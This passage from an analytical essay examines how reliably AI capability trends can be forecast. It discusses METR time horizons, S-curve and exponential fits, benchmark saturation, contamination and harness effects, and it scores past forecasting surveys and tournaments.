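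On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. These four mainly test knowledge and reasoning. The curve did worse on hard maths problems, where too many later models scored above it, and to a lesser extent on following instructions. When the researchers added 2,400 models from April 2024 to March 2026, the old curves still lay above the best results in most cases, with the main exceptions again in maths.

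According to a related fit, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, rose from 3% to 94% on the maths benchmark over the whole period covered by the data. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training had raised the scores that models could reach with a given amount of computing, and had done so far more in maths.

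This is encouraging for forecasts on stable benchmarks, but the tests were fairly easy. The main ones involved forecasts only one period ahead, usually three months, and only for amounts of computing already covered by earlier models. A forecast for 2030 has to go well beyond both limits. It's also unclear whether long technical writing would behave like knowledge or like maths. Knowing the PFAS literature probably depends on scale, but a better training method could suddenly improve how a model plans a review or checks its citations.

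### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

METR's time horizons have no upper limit, so the trend doesn't have to flatten. METR models the growth as exponential by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that an S-curve is at least as plausible. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state-of-the-art at the time. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

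A logistic curve reaches its inflection at half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection in this result, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes near GPT-5, its ceiling is below about 4.6 hours, twice that horizon.

Ge and colleagues report a squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the error in the horizon itself, while METR fits its logarithm. A curve that doubles GPT-4's four-minute horizon is off by four minutes, while one that doubles GPT-5's is off by more than two hours. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how well each curve fits the newest models. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the data they had fitted it to. They acknowledge these problems and present the S-curve as an alternative, not as a firm forecast.

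Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. The second curve rises as the first levels off, so the product can look exponential the whole time. Once the last curve flattens, growth stops unless researchers find another advance of the same size. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that such advances will keep coming.

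*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows that the next model released after the analysis landed well off the simple S-curve. METR has since put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Both are far above 4.6 hours, even allowing for METR's switch to a larger set of tasks in January.

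The slower exponential also fits these results poorly. On the larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there gives about 6.5 hours for February 2026, roughly half of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. Doubling every four months gives about 10 hours, which is reasonably close given how uncertain long horizons are. So the fast exponential fits the later data better than either the simple S-curve or the original seven-month trend.

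The results from the first half of 2026 don't yet test the two-part model much. Its second inflection, for reasoning, falls on 6 June 2026, and its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about the start of July. Only results from models released since then could distinguish the two, and METR has no usable horizons for those models. When the paper appeared as *Position* at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, its full title had changed from a question to a flat denial that AI capabilities are increasing exponentially. The first-half results hardly justify the firmer wording.

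Past data alone can't settle the matter. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that includes models up to GPT-5.2, fitted four shapes to the logarithm of the horizon. All four matched the data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for a horizon of one month:

| Shape of the trend | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | October 2030 |
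| Power law (accelerating) | January 2028 | June 2029 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The stricter success rate delays the date by more than a year for each of the first three shapes. Much of the delay comes from how the reanalysis defines 80% success, which is based on how often a model completes a random task of the given length. Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, and the very hard ones lower the average success rate. This makes the 80% horizon about a tenth of what it would be for a task of typical difficulty. People who work with METR disputed the size of this effect in the comments. One had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. The delay for strict thresholds seems real, but its length depends on modelling choices that specialists haven't agreed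 on.

Epoch AI's finding that progress has accelerated doesn't rule out a plateau. Epoch AI compared eight curves, none of which levels off, and judged them mainly on how well they predicted the next six months. A curve that keeps rising can predict six months ahead accurately several times before progress slows.

Part of the dispute is about units. In Ho and colleagues' conversion, the time horizon grows exponentially when capability rises linearly, so METR's steep curve and the ECI's steady climb describe much the same progress. But doubling the horizon may not always represent the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated how difficult each was for AI. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. A model can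 therefore extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about an hour in early 2025. Frontier models crossed the easy stretch during those two years, and each doubling since then probably represents more improvement than the earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian's result is mainly a reason not to treat every doubling as an equal step, especially if METR adds much longer tasks. They don't dispute the exponential growth on the chart.

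*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that the best guess for a poorly understood trend is that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. A start date of 2019 gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But the result depends on the start date chosen. Counting from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, the same rule gives nearly a 50% chance of another change within two years, which could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

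A change like that in the pace of improvement would affect the survey forecast more than the choice between most of the curves above. The log-odds line gives a success rate of 84% at the start of 2028. If the pace halved then, models would reach 95% in early 2035 instead of mid-2031. If it doubled, they would reach it in autumn 2029.

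## How far can test scores be trusted over several years?

A curve fitted to past scores can usefully predict when models will reach a given level only if a score of 80% in 2030 means what it means today. Over several years, that assumption often fails. The top models' scores can become too close to tell the models apart, maintainers can correct a test's questions or change its software, and developers can train models on its contents. Even if a test never changes, the same gain in score may not always reflect the same amount of progress.

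### When the top models score the same

Saturation is the state in which the top models score so close together near a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 text benchmarks. They compare the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test of n questions. They then divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference on a test of limited length:

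standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

S = e^(−R²)

The index S is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Suppose the best model answers 92% of 400 questions correctly and the fifth-best answers 88%. The standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.1056) / 20], or 0.095. Dividing the 0.04 gap between their scores by the standard error gives an R of 0.42. S is then 0.84, so the test counts as highly saturated.

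The textbook formula for the standard error divides by n instead of √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would make the largest tests look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores. The table shows the difference this makes for the same two scores, 92% and 88%.

| Questions | S with √n | S with n |
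|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

When the saturation formula used √n, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the formula. When the researchers replaced √n with n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed.

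The index also treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which five models are all stuck at 30% counts as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation when they can distinguish it from saturation near the maximum score. A forecaster should treat the two cases differently, because a trend that stalls at 30% can resume when a new kind of model arrives, while one at 95% can rise by at most 5 points.

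When the researchers analysed all the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The number of questions has an effect partly because of the formula, in which more questions lower S even if the scores stay the same. The effect of age is modest. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and that trend was not statistically significant by itself.

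Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is encouraging for tests of long reports, many of which rely on experts, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The paper's examples of expert-made tests that had lasted include ARC-AGI, but in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* page.

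Age also distorts two other comparisons. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with known faults were more saturated, but they were nearly 21 months older. Tests with free-form answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests, so asking for prose doesn't seem to make a benchmark last longer.

Tests of long reports are especially likely to saturate because they are small. On a test of 100 pass-or-fail tasks with scores around 50%, the fifth-best model would have to trail the best by about 13 points for S to drop below 0.7. Scores averaged over many rubrics vary less than pass-or-fail results, so the gap needed on tests of long reports is probably smaller. Akhtar and colleagues say that tests graded by a model judge need their own estimate of error.

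When a test saturates, a fitted trend can appear to show a slowdown in progress. If the best score goes from 88% to 91% and then 92%, progress may have slowed, or the remaining questions may be ambiguous while the models are still improving at everything else. A forecaster can end the fit where the top models become indistinguishable and switch to a harder test, but the new test will have only a short history.

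### Faulty questions and corrected tests

Faulty problems limit an honest score on SWE-bench Verified to about 84%. A model that fixes half of the sound problems would score 42%, and one that fixes 90% would score about 76%. If a forecaster fits a curve that assumes a ceiling of 100%, scores leveling off near 84% will look like a slowdown in the models' progress.

Correcting the test causes a different problem, because a curve fitted to the old and new scores together would show the correction as progress. If the maintainers remove the faulty questions, the second model's score rises from 76% to 90% even though the model hasn't changed. On the log-odds scale, that rise is as large as three years of progress at the pace measured in the MIT survey of short work answers.

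*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) describes a corrected version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems. The new version addresses errors in 42% of all the problems, and its hardest tier has 43 problems instead of 50. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the news outlet QbitAI (September 2026), the best score on the original hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected one.

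The repair can't account for much of that rise. Even if 42% of the original hardest problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the rest. But the exact slope between the two scores means little, and later scores won't be useful because Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, as happened with some SWE-bench Verified problems. A 2023 model can't have trained on a test published in 2024, but a 2026 model may well have, so contamination tends to raise the newest models' scores most. This makes the line fitted to scores over time too steep. When forecasters switch to a fresh test, the newest models lose this advantage and progress seems to stall.

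On SWE-bench Verified, broken tests lower scores and memorised fixes raise them. These two faults could partly cancel out, leaving a smooth curve that doesn't measure coding ability.

Training data can also contaminate tests of long reports. DeepResearch Bench II penalizes systems for citing the expert article on which a task is based. This catches a system that finds the article during its search, but not a model that learned the article's contents in training and cites other sources for them. Such a model could write a PFAS review by reproducing the expert's selection of studies from its training instead of selecting the studies itself.

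Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers may also gradually optimise for a test's fixed format, even if no questions leak. That would fit their finding that older tests are more saturated, but their data don't show what causes the association.

### The same model with different test software

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles that people can solve. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that presents the test to a model and carries out its actions) and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), which runs the test, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and treats the first as comparable with other models' scores.

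Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% six weeks earlier. In log-odds, the rise from there to 99.9% is 5.7 times as large as the rise to 62.7%. Part of that ratio arises because the log-odds scale stretches differences near 100%, but the rise is still more than twice as large in percentage points. A forecaster who mixed the two harnesses would therefore mistake a change of software for very fast progress.

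A forecast has to name the test harness in advance. Otherwise, two people could read the same day's results, rely on valid scores from different harnesses, and disagree about whether a model had crossed 80%.

### An audit of the forecasting record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked whether the public record can support the trends that forecasters fit to it. The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 closed and 35 with public weights. It logs model releases, test results, corrections and changes of method as separate dated events, each with its source, so readers can trace which results depend on which version of a test.

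Costa set out to relate capability to training compute but had too little data. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR 50% time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. None of the open-weight systems had a METR horizon. Developers decide what to disclose, so the gaps aren't random, and a forecaster can't safely assume that the other 55 systems resemble these seven.

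Costa also tested whether scores from two versions of a test can go on one scale. METR had measured seven systems with both the old and new versions of its task suite. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). With that slope, a horizon that doubles every seven months on the old suite would double every 5.8 months on the new one for the same models. Joining old results to new ones without a correction would therefore change the slope of the trend where they meet.

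Seven systems are too few to estimate the correction precisely. Costa calculates that bridges of this size can reliably detect only slope differences of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions. The slope also depends on the scale. For six systems measured on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in plain percentages. Because MMLU-Pro has different content, these slopes are more useful as a warning about assumptions than for converting scores between the tests.

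The link between old and new scores is even weaker for long reports. Only four systems have scores from both DeepResearch Bench's old judge and its new one. Their scores barely changed, but all four systems date from early 2025, so we can infer little from them about how the two judges would have compared on the stronger reports of late 2026.

The third problem is that the evidence comes from only a few sources. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. These 52 results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in the tasks would affect all of them.

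The audit is a preprint by a single author, and Costa describes the 62 systems as a selected sample rather than a census. Costa chose them to study compute and time horizons, which partly explains METR's large share. The shortage of compute data doesn't affect forecasts that use release dates or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead. The point about bridges between versions applies much more widely and doesn't depend on the sample, because anyone can see how few models appear both before and after most revisions.

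### Does each point mean the same amount of progress?

Suppose a test has no faulty questions, no contamination and one harness. It's still unclear whether going from 40% to 50% is as much progress as going from 80% to 90%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal intervals in this sense. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To claim that progress is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, one needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. Ranking the models doesn't require this.
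2. Test scores don't provide such a scale. A student who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four.
3. Combining tests doesn't solve the problem. The ECI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that shared shape, the scores support a ranking of models but not the distances between them.
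4. Natural units don't solve it either. Hours are equal to each other, but an extra hour of time horizon needn't be an equal gain in ability.
5. So the measures can show that models have improved, but not by how much.

Premise 4 is the least obvious, and Lewis supports it with an odd consequence of exponential growth. If the time horizon doubles every six months, it grows about 2.2-fold in seven months, so the latest seven months always add more hours than all of history before them. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance on its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, than Opus 4.5 was on having no computers at all. Lewis thinks the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case an exponential trend in hours could reflect steady progress in ability.

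Premise 3 is weaker in practice than in theory. Epoch AI's original paper on the index also tried a straight line with cut-off ends instead of the S-curve, and Lewis notes that the line fitted the data equally well. So the broad upward trend doesn't depend much on which shape is used, as long as the same one is applied to all benchmarks. The trend could be sensitive to shapes that differ between benchmarks, but nobody has shown that they differ enough to matter.

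Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both the ECI and METR's horizons, could be a distortion common to both measures. Many new reasoning benchmarks arrived at about the same time as reasoning models. If those benchmarks separate models more sharply, the same progress would produce a steeper line. Lewis found that the newer benchmarks were about 1.5 times steeper on average, but calls the analysis far from conclusive because the same pattern could arise if the index had measured the models correctly.

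Commenters on the post mostly accepted the argument but disputed its importance. One wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees. Another pointed out that even choosing a temperature scale involves convention, and engineers get by with a model that predicts the outcome they need from things they can measure. A third argued that the ECI and time horizons show the same progress in different units, which is close to Lewis's own view. Someone also suggested refitting the ECI with other curves to check whether the acceleration survives. Lewis expected that it would but did not think this would settle the matter, which makes the objection hard to test.

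Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, and revenue does come in equal units, because every dollar is worth the same as any other. But a commenter observed that Anthropic's revenue trend, if extended, would match the rest of the world's economic output in about three years, so equal units evidently don't guarantee that a trend will continue.

### Forecasts that survive the objection

Forecasting when a model will first reach a fixed threshold on a fixed test, such as 80%, doesn't require a scale with equal intervals. The crossing date is the same whether one plots the scores as percentages, in log-odds or on any other scale that keeps their order. Lewis calls extrapolating to a set threshold "fine in itself", as long as the threshold corresponds to something people care about.

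The extrapolation still depends on the scale. For the MIT survey results, switching from percentages to log-odds moved the projected date for reaching 95% by nearly three years. Forecasters can compare how well the two scales predict past data, even if neither is the true measure of ability. They can also account for the error from choosing a scale by giving a wider range of dates.

Test scores are less reliable for comparing rates of improvement. The odds of success grew more slowly on short written answers than on software tasks, but this doesn't show that writing ability improved more slowly than programming ability, because the same change in odds could represent different amounts of improvement in each. Claims that the pace of progress has doubled or will halve have the same problem unless they specify the measure.

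The earlier LessWrong post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs side by side instead of relying on one overall number. For the PFAS review, the engineers' comparison of 50 pairs provides such a milestone. The choice of this milestone still needs to be justified, because engineers might prefer a review that leads them to buy the wrong filter.

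A fixed test also becomes less informative as its material gets older, even if the model being tested stays the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated material, including news, patents and biomedical papers. The older the material behind a score, the worse that score predicted the same model's performance on newer material. Using only the latest year's score cut the prediction error by about a third compared with averaging the scores from all earlier years.

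The direction of the change varied. GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers. These were mostly short tasks such as classification and question answering, so the effect may be larger or smaller for long documents. But a model's 2025 score for reviews of PFAS research could easily overstate or understate how well it would review the literature of 2029.

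Forecasters want a test that stays the same, so that they can compare scores across years, but that also uses current topics. The 50 pairs are a reasonable compromise. The organisers can choose new topics each time, and because the consultant and the model write about the same topics, harder literature would make the task harder for both. The consultant's standard may still change, since most consultants will probably draft with a language model by 2029, and the rules would have to specify whether this is allowed.

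## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

People have published dated forecasts of AI progress for about a decade, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts' accuracy. Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, although most of the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were fairly close. Few forecasts concern writing, and those that do are about school essays and bestselling novels, not technical documents.

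### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 on where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's scores raised two of the starting values considerably.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
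|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0%; 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2.0%; 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
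| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The outcomes come from Epoch AI's article on the survey. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, OSWorld and Cybench. Measured in log-odds, it predicted about three-quarters of the actual progress on OSWorld and only half on Cybench.

Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of the field. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even so, the respondents' one-year forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld and far too low for revenue. Those who expected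 such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later.

A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some had mistakenly reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Others wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at cyberattacks and attract scrutiny.

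On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected fast progress because developers were training their models for it and because scores on other benchmarks had climbed quickly once they reached the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the result fell short of the forecast. It doubted that faulty questions were the cause, because it estimated that only 5–10% of the questions were faulty. But OpenAI's audit implies that a model could score at most about 84% without memorised answers, which is below the median forecast of 88%. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models correctly but overestimated the highest score the test allowed. However, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs, although models may have solved some of these with memorised fixes.

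The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. The median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above, so combining the two groups cancelled most of the error. The starting figure of 24% was also OpenAI's own result, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was 18.7%.

Two other outcomes need similar caution. The RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, so another model might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score is not strictly for the test people had forecast.

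The largest miss was on revenue. The survey used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue as its starting figure, but by the end of that year the three companies were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had assumed two- or threefold growth.

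The survey also included questions about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Forecasts on a question about persuasion could not be scored, because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, compared with 58% on revenue. The benchmark figures are good, but all 149 ranges for RE-Bench were tested against the same outcome, so they are far from being 149 separate tests of calibration.

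### The Forecasting Research Institute's record

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. On the AI questions, both groups had thought the eventual outcomes unlikely.

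| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models contributed to all four outcomes, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. If the outcomes always occurred together, the combined probability could be as high as each group's lowest figure, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups clearly underestimated progress, but all four errors may have come from a single large mistake.

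The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it turned out to be, and machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual but still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits simple rules. Still, the result fits Cybench, where some forecasters went wrong by not extending the trend.

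The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers since summer 2025. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, recent benchmark results suggest that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's record is much shorter than the tournament's, and some of its questions may be hard to settle. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, includes forecasts of METR's time horizon, which METR can't measure reliably above 16 hours.

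### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, ran into that limit when she forecast, on 14 January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon of any model by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

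Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that a month later the forecast already seemed "much too conservative". METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by December even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, and 68 hours if it doubled every four months. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

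The estimate of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra also relied on a simpler count of successes on the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

Cotra's January forecast could still turn out to be right, but we may never find out, because METR would need longer tasks to establish whether a model has passed 24 hours. METR's result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is already above her 20th percentile. Unlike some of the Cybench forecasters, Cotra extended the trend and allowed for faster progress, but she gave most weight to six years of data when the last two years would have been a better guide.

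### The Metaculus tournament

Older forecasts show the same pattern on benchmarks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

For each question, Metaculus combined the individual forecasts into one distribution of possible results. Prieto then found the percentile of that distribution where the true result fell. If forecasts have no bias, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100, and they did for all the questions together.

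Although the results were evenly spread overall, forecasts erred in opposite directions on different topics. Benchmark scores tended to be higher than expected, while computing hardware and the number of research papers grew less than expected. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain that difference.

Prieto saw several problems with reading this as a sign that AI does better on tests than outside them. A temporary rise in the price of graphics chips caused the largest errors on the hardware questions, and some of those questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. The AI Digest survey doesn't fit that reading well either, since its forecasters underestimated revenue more than any benchmark.

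Accuracy was modest overall. Metaculus scores a forecast by comparing the probability it gave to values near the true result with the probability those values would get if every value in the range were equally likely. The AI forecasts typically gave 1.6 times as much, compared with 4.5 times for all of the site's questions with numerical answers. A Metaculus employee objected that this comparison is unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site. Within the tournament, though, forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

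Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but expected forecasters to have learned from the error. In the AI Digest results from two years later, forecasts were close on most benchmarks and too high on one, which gives that expectation some support.

### What researchers expected in 2016

The longest record comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The first drew answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those she contacted. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that each respondent saw only some of the milestones, and that a single milestone might have had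 as few as 24 answers.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the milestones in February 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 had happened, while the experts' probabilities implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

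| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' actual forecasts | 0.19 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner or later | 0.26–0.27 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

The experts therefore had the overall pace about right. Levermore sees the poor score of the shuffled forecasts as a sign that the experts also knew which areas would advance fastest, but this evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The score of 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle, and an average shuffle would score about 0.27, based on the counts Levermore published.

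A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who knew the general pace of progress but nothing about the individual tasks. By giving every milestone the experts' average probability, 29%, that forecaster would have scored 0.215, only slightly worse than the experts' 0.19. The experts' true advantage may be larger, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down, usually to 10% or 50%, which worsened their score.

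### The writing milestones

*Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay for the magazine Asterisk, uses the same survey and its 2022 edition. It lists the researchers' median estimate of the year by which each milestone would have an even chance of being reached. The table below shows the milestones closest to writing, with Alexander's 2023 verdicts.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Met by 2023? |
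|---|---|---|---|
| An essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | Yes, 2023 |
| Good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2032 | Yes, 2022 |
| A novel that becomes a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | No |
| New theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | No |

Between 2016 and 2022, forecasts moved two and six years further away for the two tasks that language models were about to master, and 14 and 29 years closer for the two hardest tasks.

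It isn't always clear who decides whether a milestone has been met. The survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, whereas Levermore counted only what laboratories had shown in public. His 90% interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15. Alexander mentions three judges, but he marks eleven milestones as met in his essay's table for 2016 and nine in its table for 2022. The two extra milestones, transcribing speech and rebuilding a scene from video, count as early successes in the 2016 table, so they affect whether the 2016 experts look too cautious.

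Even the date when AI could first write a school essay is debatable. Alexander's table gives 2023, but his introduction gives 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. If 2022 is correct, the famous forecast was off by a year instead of exactly right.

Bestseller status is a poor measure of writing, because sales also depend on publicity and the author's name. A publisher also might not disclose that a model wrote the book. Length is no longer an obstacle, since GPT-5's stories averaged around 100,000 words in Tanaka-Ishii's study.

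The theorem milestone is the closest of any in these two editions to a research paper. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may already have met it, if mathematicians judge any of the results hard enough for a top journal. If they do, the milestone came 40 years before the 2016 median forecast and 11 years before the 2022 one, but it does not measure how well the manuscripts explain their results.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the median forecasts from successive editions of the AI Impacts survey for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026, more than 18 months later.

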